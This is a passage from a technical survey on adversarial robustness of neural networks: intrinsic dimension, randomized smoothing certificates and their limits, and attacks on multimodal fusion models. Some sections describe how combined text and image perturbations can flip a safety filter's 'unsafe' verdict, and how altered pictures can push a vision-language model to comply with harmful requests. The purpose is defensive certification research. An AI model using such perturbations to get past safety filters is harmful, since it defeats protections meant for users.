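A more specific explanation uses intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways real data vary. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) compares image sizes of 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side, using photographs of dogs and churches. The input dimension rose from 12,288 to 307,200, but one estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 29 to 31. Nearly all the added directions are ones along which real pictures hardly vary.

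Ordinary training does little to constrain how a network responds to changes along these directions. Suppose every training picture has the same grey border. A weight attached to a border pixel then adds the same amount every time, so training can use it as a constant, and no clean picture will reveal a problem. But an attacker can change the output by changing the border.

Haldar and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer networks trained to convergence on data in well-separated clusters. Such a network classifies new clean examples correctly with high probability. But as the gap between input dimension and intrinsic dimension grows, the ℓ∞ change needed to fool it along the unused directions shrinks towards zero, while the ℓ2 change levels off. This agrees with the √d rule, since spreading a fixed ℓ2 change over more values changes each one less.

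They tested the idea by adding grey borders to MNIST digits, which leaves the distances between pictures unchanged. Wider borders made the networks easier to fool, and the size of the ℓ2 change needed to fool them levelled off as predicted. Borders had the same effect on Fashion-MNIST under ℓ∞ attacks, as did increasing the resolution of the dog and church images. In a simulation with the input dimension fixed at 2,000, networks became more robust as the intrinsic dimension rose.

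By this account, the effect of a new modality depends on how much information it adds to the existing inputs. A redundant depth map adds mostly unused directions, and a channel with the same number of values but more independent content would add fewer unused ones. However, the experiments enlarged or padded single pictures and did not add a second modality.

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* that removing unused directions does not solve the problem in practice. Compressing pictures to their main directions of variation has not made networks as robust as we would expect if unused directions were the only cause.

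The follow-up paper attributes the remaining vulnerability to slow learning. Suppose a network must tell birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird, so the network also needs to learn about beaks. A beak is either present or absent, so this feature varies much less than wing length, and gradient descent learns to use it more slowly. In the simple linear models that the paper analyses, the number of training steps needed to learn a feature grows with the square of the ratio between the two features' spreads, so a feature that varies a tenth as much takes about a hundred times as long.

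Until the network learns the second feature, it may classify every training example correctly but with a boundary very close to some of them. Training for much longer should help, and the experiments seem to support this. After 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, a network kept about 60% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, where ordinary networks usually score zero.

That figure probably overstates the network's robustness, because the experiments used only projected gradient descent. After thousands of passes through the training data, a network's predictions can become so confident that the gradient of its loss almost vanishes, and the attack then fails because it has no direction to follow. Checking the figure would require stronger attacks, like those that broke defensive distillation.

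Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, by contrast, found that training past the lowest loss made their networks much less robust, and that stopping early helped. Batch normalization, a common step that rescales the values inside a network during training, may explain part of the disagreement. Haldar and colleagues saw no gain from long training in networks with batch normalization, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used it in at least some of their networks.

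### How much of the input space counts as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study which inputs a network would accept as a cat, rather than how pictures vary. They define the network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence.

Each sample of the set starts as random noise, which is adjusted along the gradient until the confidence passes 90%. The participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², measures the dimension of these samples. Each λ is their variance along one principal direction. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

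For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real pictures of one class. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for real pictures. On ImageNet, the participation ratio exceeded 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for an ordinary ResNet-50, but was only about 20 for real pictures. The mismatch therefore grows with input size, because the network's set fills nearly all the new dimensions and the set of real pictures does not.

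Salvatore and colleagues argue that this is why adversarial examples exist. A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every point, so a picture of a dog is almost always close to one the network calls a cat. In their simplified model, the set is an ellipsoid placed at random in the space of 32 by 32 colour pictures. As its dimension rises from very low to full, its average squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50.

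The simplified model still puts the set farther away than real attacks move a picture. A squared distance of 50 is a Euclidean distance of about 7, while an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 moves such a picture by at most 1.7. High dimension brings the set much closer in this model, but something else must account for the rest of the gap.

The main evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. The more robust a network was, the lower the dimension of the sets of inputs it assigned to each class, and the farther those sets lay from random noise. The participation ratio, a measure of dimension, was about 250 for the most robust networks, still far above the value of 10 for real pictures. Samples from most networks' sets looked like noise, but in the most robust networks, samples from a few low-dimensional classes resembled a horse, a dog or a deer.

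This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sampling method itself links dimension to fragility. The search begins with noise and stops as soon as the network is 90% confident. If a tiny change is enough, the sample is still almost pure noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions. A fragile network therefore gets a high participation ratio almost automatically. Robust networks also have more difficulty reaching the 90% threshold, since their confidence is typically only 60% to 70% even on real pictures they classify correctly. An experiment that lowered the dimension directly and then measured robustness would be a better test of cause and effect.

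The result also holds for CLIP, which was trained on images and text together. Salvatore and colleagues searched for 224 by 224 inputs that matched a caption about twice as well as real photographs typically do. For "a photo of a bedroom", the participation ratio was above 135,000, and the samples looked like noise. A caption made of random letters gave about the same figure, so training on text had not limited CLIP's strong matches for the bedroom caption to images that a person would recognise as bedrooms.

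## How much robustness can be proved when inputs are large or mixed?

Proving robustness requires a certificate, which gives a lower bound on a network's robust accuracy, because attacks give only an upper bound. Randomized smoothing is the certification method that scales best to large networks, and it works with any number of modalities. For large inputs, it can prove much less under an ℓ∞ budget than under an ℓ2 budget. For mixed inputs, adding a channel that an attacker can alter lowers the certified budget per channel, unless the new channel also makes the model more reliable under noise.

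### How randomized smoothing works

The method runs a network, called the base classifier, on many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote among its predictions. It treats the network as a black box.

1. Choose a noise level σ and make n copies of the picture, adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value.
2. Run the base classifier on each copy and count the votes for each label.
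3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound v on the share of votes that the leading label would get from infinitely many copies.
4. If v is above one half, return that label with the certified ℓ2 radius R = σ·Φ⁻¹(v). Otherwise, abstain.

With σ = 0.5, a 90% vote certifies a radius of 0.64 and a 99% vote certifies 1.16. The certificate applies to the vote, not to the base classifier, so the deployed system has to use the vote.

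In the proof, an attacker moves the picture by a distance r. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, while the region that the base classifier labels "cat" stays fixed. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, of all regions that contain a share v of the original cloud, the one that loses the most is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's move. Its share falls from v to Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r = σ·Φ⁻¹(v). The real "cat" region can lose no more than this half-space does.

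The number of copies limits the radius. At 99.9% confidence, 10,000 unanimous votes prove only that v is at least 99.93%, so the radius cannot exceed 3.2σ. Stronger noise raises this limit but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

The vote also has to count every noisy copy, including any the system discards. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) studies systems that discard some copies, such as those on which the network is unsure. If a system discards 90% of the copies and the network labels 90% of the remainder "cat", only 9% of all copies were labelled "cat", and the proof applies to that 9% share. In one of the paper's examples, the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, although the label changes at a distance of 0.10. Counting the discarded copies gives the correct radius.

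### Why the ℓ∞ guarantee shrinks

The formula for R does not contain the input dimension d, but the formula for converting R to an ℓ∞ budget does. An attacker who can change each of d values by ε can make an ℓ2 change of ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R certifies an ℓ∞ budget of only R/√d. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 certifies 4.6/255 for a 32 by 32 colour image (3,072 values) and 0.66/255 for a 224 by 224 one (150,528 values).

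Certifying the usual budget of 8/255 at the larger size would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even with 10,000 unanimous votes, the noise level σ would have to be about 3.8, nearly four times the range from black to white, which would make a photograph unrecognisable.

Other kinds of noise do not solve this. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider any noise that draws each value independently from the same symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. With two labels, they prove that the largest ℓp radius such noise can certify is at most

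σ·d^(1/p − 1/2) / √(2(1 − v))

For p above 2, this limit shrinks as d grows, and for ℓ∞ it shrinks as 1/√d. Gaussian noise certifies a radius of σ·d^(1/p − 1/2)·Φ⁻¹(v), which scales with d in the same way. At a 90% vote, the limit is 2.24σ·d^(1/p − 1/2) and Gaussian noise reaches 1.28σ·d^(1/p − 1/2), so no other independent noise of the same strength could certify a radius even twice as large.

The proof uses a base classifier like the brightness test, which compares the sum of all d values with a threshold. The noise changes this sum by only about σ√d, while an attacker who shifts every value by ε changes it by εd, so a shift of about σ/√d per value is enough to reverse the vote.

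Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, extend the limit to every noise distribution, including those in which the values depend on one another. If a certificate is to hold for every base classifier, no classifier can be allowed to tell the noise from a shifted copy of it. The noise must therefore be large in every direction in which the attacker can move far. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, there are at least d/2 perpendicular directions in which the attacker can move by ε√d. Adding up the noise needed in each of them gives

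average variance per value ≥ ε²·d·(1 − δ) / (800δ²)

where δ is the lead over the runner-up above which the certificate must hold. For a budget of 8/255 and a lead of 50 percentage points, this requires a standard deviation of at least 0.09 at 32 by 32 and 0.61 at 224 by 224. Gaussian noise would actually need about 18 at the larger size, so the theorem is more useful for the rate of growth than for the exact amount. Blum and colleagues conclude that certifying an ℓ2 radius and dividing it by √d is almost the best that smoothing can do for ℓ∞.

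### A limit on the proof, not on classifiers

These theorems limit guarantees that use only the vote and must therefore hold for every base classifier that could have produced that vote. A particular classifier may be much more robust than smoothing can prove.

For example, a classifier might test only whether the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.5. If that pixel is fully white, an ℓ∞ attacker needs to change it by 0.5, or 127.5/255, however large the picture is. With σ = 0.5, 84% of the noisy copies keep the correct label, which certifies an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. For a 224 by 224 picture, the certified ℓ∞ budget is then 0.33/255, almost 400 times smaller than the change the attacker needs. The proof uses only the vote, which could be the same for a classifier that adds up all the pixels, so the budget has to hold for that classifier too.

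Methods that analyse a network layer by layer can use such information. They are not subject to these theorems, but they scale poorly to large networks.

### Attempts to certify more

Two different methods are called "Dual Randomized Smoothing". The earlier one, from Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, splits each picture into two smaller ones. In every 2 by 2 block, one sub-picture keeps the two pixels on one diagonal and the other keeps the remaining two. A separate classifier votes on noisy copies of each sub-picture, and the certified radius is

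R = (σ/√2)·(Φ⁻¹(v₁) + Φ⁻¹(v₂))

If the vote on each half is as clear as the vote on the whole picture, splitting makes the certified radius √2 times larger. Neighbouring pixels are similar enough that this condition nearly holds. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that a system labels correctly and certifies to at least a given radius. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, splitting raised certified accuracy from 57.8% to 67.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 46.2% to 53.4% on ImageNet, with a diffusion model removing noise before classification.

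Xia and colleagues present splitting a picture into two sub-pictures as a way to ease the curse of dimensionality in ℓ2. They cite an upper bound on the radius that falls as 1/√d, where d is the number of values in the picture. But that bound is also proportional to the typical length of the noise, which grows as √d if σ is fixed, so at fixed σ the bound does not shrink as d grows. Their own limit falls as 1/√m + 1/√n for sub-pictures with m and n values. With equal halves, this is 2√2/√d, so splitting improves the constant but not the rate.

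The later method, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), uses a second network to estimate a suitable noise level for each picture. Strong noise is needed to certify large radii, but it lowers accuracy at small ones. An attacker might try to change the chosen noise level, so the method smooths the second network too and uses the smaller of the two certified radii. Certifying a CIFAR-10 picture took 22.6 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

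The table gives their certified accuracy on ImageNet. Multiscale is an earlier method that also adapts the noise to the picture. The second row converts each radius into an ℓ∞ budget for a 224 by 224 picture.

| ℓ2 radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent ℓ∞ budget | 0 | 0.33/255 | 0.66/255 | 0.99/255 | 1.31/255 |
| Fixed noise, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
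| Fixed noise, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Noise chosen by a second network | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Adapting the noise to each image lets one system cover the whole range of radii, but a fixed noise level of 0.5 did slightly better at every radius it could certify. On CIFAR-10, the same fixed level also beat the adaptive method at radii of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25.

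These results also confirm that large images are not a problem for ℓ2 certificates. At a radius of 0.5, the best fixed noise level certified 57.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 64.4% of ImageNet images, although ImageNet has far larger images and a thousand classes. The ImageNet classifier was also a larger network, so image size is not the only difference. But none of these methods comes near certifying an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on ImageNet.

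### What a second channel has to contribute

Gaussian smoothing extends easily to two continuous channels, such as a picture and a sound. Suppose the noise levels are σ₁ and σ₂ and the attacker's ℓ2 budgets are ε₁ and ε₂. Dividing each channel by its own noise level gives both the same noise, and the ordinary proof then applies to the joint input. The prediction is certified if

√((ε₁/σ₁)² + (ε₂/σ₂)²) < Φ⁻¹(v)

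The right-hand side is the vote's margin. A 90% vote gives a margin of 1.28, so an attacker who can reach only one channel must change it by at least 1.28 noise levels. If the attacker changes both channels equally, the guarantee drops to 1.28/√2, or 0.91 noise levels in each.

Restoring 1.28 in each of two channels under equal attack requires a margin of 1.81, which takes a 96.5% vote. With four channels, it takes 99.5%. An added channel therefore weakens the guarantee for each channel unless it brings enough evidence to raise the vote to the level required.

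In the earlier Gaussian two-sensor example, we can calculate how much evidence is enough. If the noisy camera alone has a margin of m₁ and the noisy microphone alone has a margin of m₂, the best combination of independent readings has a margin of √(m₁² + m₂²). Two channels with margins of 1.28 give 1.81, which corresponds to a 96.5% vote. When an attack perturbs both channels equally, adding the new channel does not reduce the certified budget per channel if it is at least as informative as the old one. A weaker channel reduces the budget per channel but still raises the total.

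The certificate can shrink even when the classifier ignores the added channel, so this loss does not contradict the ignore-the-channel argument. Suppose the base classifier ignores the sound and still gets a 90% vote. No change to the sound can have any effect, but the formula still certifies only 0.91 noise levels in each channel, because the proof does not use the fact that the classifier ignores the sound. The designer can build this into the certificate by raising σ₂. As the noise drowns out the sound, ε₂/σ₂ approaches zero, and the guarantee for the picture returns to 1.28 noise levels. Intermediate values of σ₂ let the designer rely less on a channel that an attacker can change a lot.

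The number of values in the new channel matters only if the attacker's budget depends on it. Suppose the attacker can change every value by the same amount, and an engineer adds a depth map of 50,176 values to a 224 by 224 colour picture. With the same noise level and the same vote, the ℓ∞ budget certified by an ℓ2 radius of 1 falls from 0.66/255 to 0.57/255, because the attacker's ℓ2 reach grows by 15%. The √d rule for untrained networks gives the same growth.

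Xia and colleagues' proof suggests another way to combine channels, because it does not require the two parts to come from one picture. Smooth a camera classifier and a sound classifier separately, and add their vote shares. With two labels, an attacker can change the result only if

ε₁/σ₁ + ε₂/σ₂ ≥ Φ⁻¹(v₁) + Φ⁻¹(v₂)

If each classifier has a 90% vote, the right-hand side is 2.56, so the attacker needs 1.28 noise levels in each channel or 2.56 in one. This guarantee is as strong as that of a joint model with a 96.5% vote when both channels are attacked equally, and stronger when only one is attacked. But separate classifiers fail on tasks that neither channel can solve alone, such as deciding whether a voice belongs to a face.

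For real sensors, measurement is needed to tell whether an extra channel adds more robustness than it removes. *COMMIT* (2024) certifies the robustness of multi-sensor fusion systems to semantic transformations, which change the scene in a meaningful way instead of adding noise-like patterns. In its tests, current fusion models were more robust than single-sensor models, and robustness varied considerably with the design of the fusion. A semantic transformation such as a rotation affects all the sensors through the same few parameters, so the attacker's budget need not grow with each sensor. This makes it an easier test for fusion than separate attacks on every channel.

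### Voting on small samples of each modality

Gaussian noise does not protect against an attacker who can completely replace a few video frames. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) certifies predictions against such attacks by having the model classify many small random sub-samples of the input and returning the most common label. Each sub-sample keeps kᵢ of the nᵢ elements (pixels, video frames or audio samples) in each modality i and deletes the rest.

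If the attacker changes rᵢ elements in each modality, the chance that a sub-sample contains none of them is

q = ∏ C(nᵢ − rᵢ, kᵢ) / C(nᵢ, kᵢ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from n. The attack can affect only the remaining share, 1 − q. In the worst case, all those votes move from the leading label to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if its lead is at least 2(1 − q), apart from a tiny rounding correction.

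Wang and colleagues tested this on RAVDESS, a set of recordings in which actors express emotions. Each recording has 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames, of which the method kept 5 video frames and 1,000 audio frames. If an attacker changes eight video frames, the top label must lead by 65 percentage points. If the attacker also changes eight audio frames, it must lead by 78 points. The chances of missing the changed frames in each channel multiply, so every additional channel under attack raises the required lead.

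With eight frames changed in each modality, MMCert certified correct predictions for more than 40% of recordings, while randomized ablation, a method designed for single images, certified none. Randomized ablation pools all the frames and keeps 3,000 at random, which on average preserves the same fraction of each modality. MMCert can keep a larger fraction of the video, which has few frames, than of the audio.

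The comparison depends partly on the number of sub-samples. Each method used only 100 per recording, and at 99.9% confidence even a unanimous vote of 100 proves a lead of less than 90 points. Randomized ablation needed a lead of 92 points in this test, so it could not have certified anything. MMCert's certified accuracy dropped to zero at ten changed frames per modality for the same reason, because the required lead there is 93 points. With more sub-samples, MMCert could certify some predictions at ten or eleven changed frames but none at twelve, where an attacker can affect more than half of the sub-samples.

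Changing existing frames was the most damaging attack. With ten frames added to each modality, MMCert certified more than 40% of recordings, and with ten deleted from each, it certified more than 60%.

The designer can again rely less on the input that is more exposed to attack. Wang and colleagues tested this on KITTI Road, a dataset for marking the drivable road from a colour picture and a depth map, by varying how many pixels they kept from each. When the attacker could change more depth pixels than colour pixels, keeping mostly colour pixels gave better guarantees. When the attacker could change equal numbers of each, the ratio of colour to depth pixels kept hardly mattered.

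### Why text and image certificates do not combine

Text needs a different kind of noise from images because adding 0.1 to a word makes no sense. A smoothing method can instead replace words at random and certify that the vote will not change if an attacker changes up to a given number of words. An engineer might hope to certify the text and the image separately and claim both guarantees at once.

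Separate certificates for two channels do not combine into one that covers an attacker who changes both. With Gaussian noise in each channel, the same vote certifies a smaller change to each when the attacker changes both than when the attacker changes only one. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that separate certificates do not combine for text and images either.

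Their counterexample has two possible noisy texts, *a* and *b*. The text attack multiplies the probability of *b* by a large factor *M* and slightly lowers that of *a*, since the two must still add up to 1. The image receives Gaussian noise, and the attacker shifts it by a distance *r*. The worst-case classifier for this joint attack applies a single threshold to the sum of two terms, one for how much more likely the attack makes the noisy text and one for how far the noisy image lies in the direction of the attacker's shift. The threshold on the image therefore depends on the text, which is impossible with separate thresholds for text and image.

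For example, suppose the text is one word, which the noise keeps 75% of the time and otherwise swaps for a second word. If an attacker enters the second word instead, the original appears only 25% of the time. Suppose also that a safety filter labels 90% of the noisy copies of the clean input "unsafe", and the attacker wants to bring this below 50%.

| Attack | Lowest possible "unsafe" vote |
|---|---|
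| None | 90% |
| Swap the word | 70% |
| Shift the image by one noise level | 61% |
| Both | 42% |

Each attack is harmless on its own, as separate certificates would correctly show, but together they can reverse the decision. In the worst case, the filter outputs "unsafe" for the first word unless the image noise exceeds 2.5 noise levels in the attacker's direction, but the cut-off for the second word is only 0.3. The combined attack makes the second word common and pushes the image past that lower cut-off.

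Delattre and colleagues' joint certificate finds this worst case directly. Let p(z) be the probability that the noise turns the clean text into z, p′(z) the same probability after the attack, and γ(z) = p′(z)/p(z). For an image change of ε, the method finds the one threshold t at which the worst-case classifier matches the clean vote v:

Σ p(z)·Φ( (σ/ε)·(ln t − ln γ(z)) + ε/(2σ) ) = v

The lowest vote after the attack is then

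Σ p′(z)·Φ( (σ/ε)·(ln t − ln γ(z)) − ε/(2σ) )

The method repeats this for every text change that the budget allows and keeps the lowest result. The image noise makes the calculation simpler than for text alone, because the total on the left rises smoothly as t changes instead of jumping in steps, so exactly one t fits.

### Posts that are harmful only in combination

Delattre and colleagues tested the certificate on 400 examples in which a caption and a picture are harmless separately but harmful together. They took the examples from Hateful Memes, a dataset of offensive image-and-text posts, and classified them with LLaVA-Guard, a model that checks content for safety. Separate certificates for the caption and the picture could not certify the "unsafe" label, because that label is correct only for the two together.

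The attacker could append tokens to the caption and change the picture within an ℓ2 budget. With three appended tokens and an image budget of 0.5, certified accuracy was 38% at σ = 0.5 and 36% at σ = 1.0. With five or more tokens, almost nothing could be certified. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an image budget of 0.5 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 picture changes each value by about a third of a brightness step.

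These figures also depend on a very low threshold. The smoothed filter blocks a post if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies look unsafe. If four copies out of 10,000 look unsafe, that is enough to establish, at the study's 99% confidence level, that the post exceeds the threshold. This makes an "unsafe" verdict easy to certify, but the filter would also block a harmless post that occasionally looks unsafe under noise.

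Certifying both modalities together gave only slightly weaker guarantees than certifying one alone. Among 100 examples that at least one method could certify, image-only smoothing had an average radius of 3.99, and text-only smoothing withstood an average of 3.26 appended tokens. The joint method had an average radius of 3.76 with one appended token, and withstood an average of 3.07 appended tokens.

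The drop in certified robustness was larger when the attacker could replace any word in the caption. The method could withstand an average of 1.02 replaced tokens for text alone, but only 0.33 with the joint certificate. Some of these failures are unavoidable because one word can change the caption's meaning. In an example from Delattre and colleagues, replacing "love" with "hate" in "Look how many people love you" can change the verdict. If the correct label changes too, it would be a mistake to certify robustness against that replacement.

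They also tried MMCert-style sub-sampling on about 100 of these examples, and it certified none. When the method kept half of the text tokens and image patches, the average "unsafe" vote fell from 100% to 12%. Since 12% is still far above the 0.0046% threshold, the zero count must come from a stricter threshold, so the two methods were not tested in the same way.

The conclusion probably still holds. If a method keeps half of the tokens, each token appears in half of the sub-samples, so changing one token could lower the vote by up to 50 percentage points. In the worst case, that would eliminate a 12% vote. At every other setting, the average vote was also lower than the share of elements kept, down to 1.8% when the method kept 5%.

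Sub-sampling suits emotion recognition because many frames show the same expression. In a hateful meme, however, the meaning may depend on one word and one object, and random deletion often removes one or both. Keeping the whole picture but only 20% of the text did not help, and neither did the reverse.

Such posts are a small part of what a safety filter processes. In MM-SafetyBench, a broader set of 1,680 test cases, only 7.5% were harmful only in combination. On those cases, the method gave similar results without retuning, with averages of 3.37 for the radius and 3.62 for appended tokens.

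### Certifying models that write free text

Smoothing works by counting votes for labels, but a vision-language model answers in sentences. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by using a second language model to sort the answers into labels, such as harmful and harmless, which are then counted as votes. The same approach works for a robot controller with a fixed list of commands.

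They applied the method to LLaVA 1.6, an open model, with harmful requests and pictures that an attacker alters to make the model comply. The method adds noise only to the picture, so the certificate does not cover changes to the prompt. It also does not cover a legible instruction placed in the picture if the instruction changes the pixels by more than the certified radius.

Seferis and colleagues prove that the usual radius is still valid when the judge makes mistakes, provided its error rate is below one half. If the judge labels a share u of the answers harmless and has an error rate of e, the true share is (u − e)/(1 − 2e), which is at least u whenever u exceeds one half. For example, if the judge labels 90% of the answers harmless and has a 5% error rate, the true share is 94.4%.

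This proof assumes that the judge is as likely to pass a harmful answer as to flag a harmless one. Suppose only 45% of the answers are harmless, and the judge passes a fifth of the harmful ones but never flags a harmless one. It would then count 56% of the answers as harmless, so the method could certify a "harmless" verdict even though most answers are harmful. A proof that relies on a safety judge therefore needs a separate error rate for each kind of mistake.

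The main practical obstacle is the number of answers the model has to generate. Seferis and colleagues found that using 100 noisy copies instead of 10,000 reduced the certified radius by about half and the certified accuracy by about 15%. On four A100 graphics cards, certification took 1.6 seconds for up to 50 copies, about as long as generating a single answer. It took 2.8 seconds for 100 and 38 seconds for 1,000.

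Certifying text and image together took Delattre and colleagues about 500 seconds per example with 10,000 copies on one H100 card, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone. Nearly all of that time went into running the safety model, and the joint calculation added less than a second. A faster version took 44 seconds, but the average certified radius fell from 2.07 to 1.55 and the average number of tokens from 1.48 to 1.23.

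## Does a second modality protect against attacks on the first?

A second modality can protect a system against attacks on the first, but not reliably. If an attacker alters the picture, the sound and text may still indicate the right answer and outweigh the altered input. Single-source robustness is a model's accuracy when an attack or fault affects one channel and leaves the others clean. A fused model is robust in this sense only if it falls back on the clean channels, and standard training often fails to produce this behavior.

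To show whether the second modality helped, an experiment must compare the fused model with a single-modality model on the same task. Three studies have compared the two under attack.

### Fused and single-channel models on the same task

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) built four detectors to find cars, pedestrians and cyclists in street scenes. One used only a camera, one used only LiDAR, and two used both, one joining the raw inputs and the other joining features extracted separately from each sensor. All four had the same basic design and started from random weights. On clean scenes from the Waymo driving dataset, the fused detectors had a mean average precision (a detection score from 0 to 1) of 0.361 and 0.350, against 0.322 for the camera and 0.238 for LiDAR. Under an attack on one sensor, the fused detectors usually scored higher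 than the detector that used only that sensor. The advantage was large for the detector that joined the raw inputs when the attack covered the whole camera image.

Li and colleagues compared sound classifiers on AudioSet, a collection of about 2 million video clips with 527 kinds of sound, and found that adding video helped only when the attacker could not reach it. With only the audio under attack, adding clean video raised the score from 0.183 to 0.310. With both channels under attack, the fused model scored 0.182, so the advantage disappeared.

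Li and colleagues also state a theorem that, for a fused network, there is at least one clip on which an attacker can change the network's answer by altering only the sound or only the video, within a threshold set for that channel. The theorem refutes the idea that fusion always protects, but it does not show that fused models are less robust on average, because it would hold even for a network that resisted the attack on every other clip.

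A newer medical study, *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems* (Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues, 2025), reaches the more optimistic conclusion that multimodal models are more resilient than single-modality ones. The task was to classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, using two images and a written report for each patient. The table gives figures for the study's late-fusion model, which combines the separate predictions of an image classifier and a text classifier. The F1 score penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.

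| Task and score | Attack | Single-channel model | Fused model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet, mean average precision | None | 0.383 (audio) | 0.427 |
| AudioSet, mean average precision | Audio | 0.183 (audio) | 0.310 |
| AudioSet, mean average precision | Audio and video | 0.183 (audio) | 0.182 |
| Chest X-rays, F1 | Images | 0.0 (images) | 92.25 |
| Chest X-rays, F1 | Text | 37.32 (text) | 33.04 |

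The fused X-ray model was almost immune to an attack that completely defeated the image classifier. But when the attacker replaced words in the report with synonyms and left the images unchanged, the fused model did slightly worse than the text classifier alone.

The text in this test included the findings and impression sections of the radiology report, which often state whether anything is wrong, so a model given this text hardly needs the images. Mozhegova and colleagues credit the strong language model for much of the fused model's success. The result therefore shows that a very informative second modality can protect a weak first one, but it is little evidence that the weak one can protect the informative one.

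### How one attacked channel can beat two clean ones

With three channels, the clean ones outnumber the attacked one, so outvoting should be easier. Yang, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, using three tasks with three channels each:

- EPIC-Kitchens asks for the action in a first-person kitchen video, such as a particular verb and object. The channels are video frames, motion between frames, and sound.
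- KITTI asks for the position of cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The channels are a colour picture, a depth map from LiDAR, and a depth map from a pair of cameras.
- CMU-MOSI asks whether a film reviewer's opinion is positive or negative. The channels are video, voice and words.

The attacker could change each pixel value by about 8 levels, or 16 on KITTI, and replace one word per sentence in the film reviews. The table gives action accuracy, average precision for cars, and accuracy on the two-class sentiment task, all as percentages. Standard fusion joins the features from the three encoders and trains on clean data. The last column is for a model that never receives the attacked modality.

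| Task (clean score with standard fusion) | Attacked channel | Standard fusion | Fusion with a consistency check | Model without that channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens (30.2) | Frames | 0.0 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| EPIC-Kitchens (30.2) | Motion | 0.0 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| EPIC-Kitchens (30.2) | Sound | 0.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| KITTI, cars (93.5) | Colour picture | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| KITTI, cars (93.5) | LiDAR depth | 1.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
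| KITTI, cars (93.5) | Stereo depth | 3.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| CMU-MOSI (79.8) | Voice | 56.9 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| CMU-MOSI (79.8) | Video | 51.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| CMU-MOSI (79.8) | Words | 39.5 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

The two clean channels usually contained enough information for a good answer. On KITTI, a model without the colour picture scored 90.4 on cars, but the standard three-channel model scored 14.3 when that picture was attacked. On CMU-MOSI, replacing one word per sentence pushed the standard model's accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing.

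Yang and colleagues report that on EPIC-Kitchens and KITTI, the standard fused models did not perform significantly better than single-channel models under the same attack. Their main results tables include only fused models, so the tables show that the clean channels failed to protect the system, but not whether adding them made it more vulnerable.

Averaging the outputs of three separate models did no better. As in the earlier three-sensor example, a large enough shift in one channel can outweigh the other two in an average but not in a majority vote.

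The attacker does not need to know how the system combines its modalities. Yang and colleagues built attacks against a classifier that used only one modality, then gave the fused model the altered input along with clean inputs from the other two. Action accuracy on EPIC-Kitchens still fell to 0.4% or less.

### Checking the channels against one another

The defence that Yang and colleagues propose looks for the channel that disagrees with the others.

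1. Each channel passes through its own encoder, which produces a list of features.
2. An "odd-one-out" network compares the lists. For each channel i, it estimates the probability oᵢ that this is the altered one, and it also estimates the probability that none is.
3. Several small fusion networks run side by side. Each leaves out one channel, and a final one uses them all.
4. The system adds up their outputs, weighted by the probabilities from step 2.

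If the odd-one-out network assigns a 95% probability to the picture being the altered channel, 95% of the weight goes to the fusion network that doesn't use the picture. Yang and colleagues trained the system on attacks that altered one channel at a time and were built against the whole system, including the odd-one-out network. They left the encoders unchanged, so on KITTI they trained only about 3.3% of the parameters.

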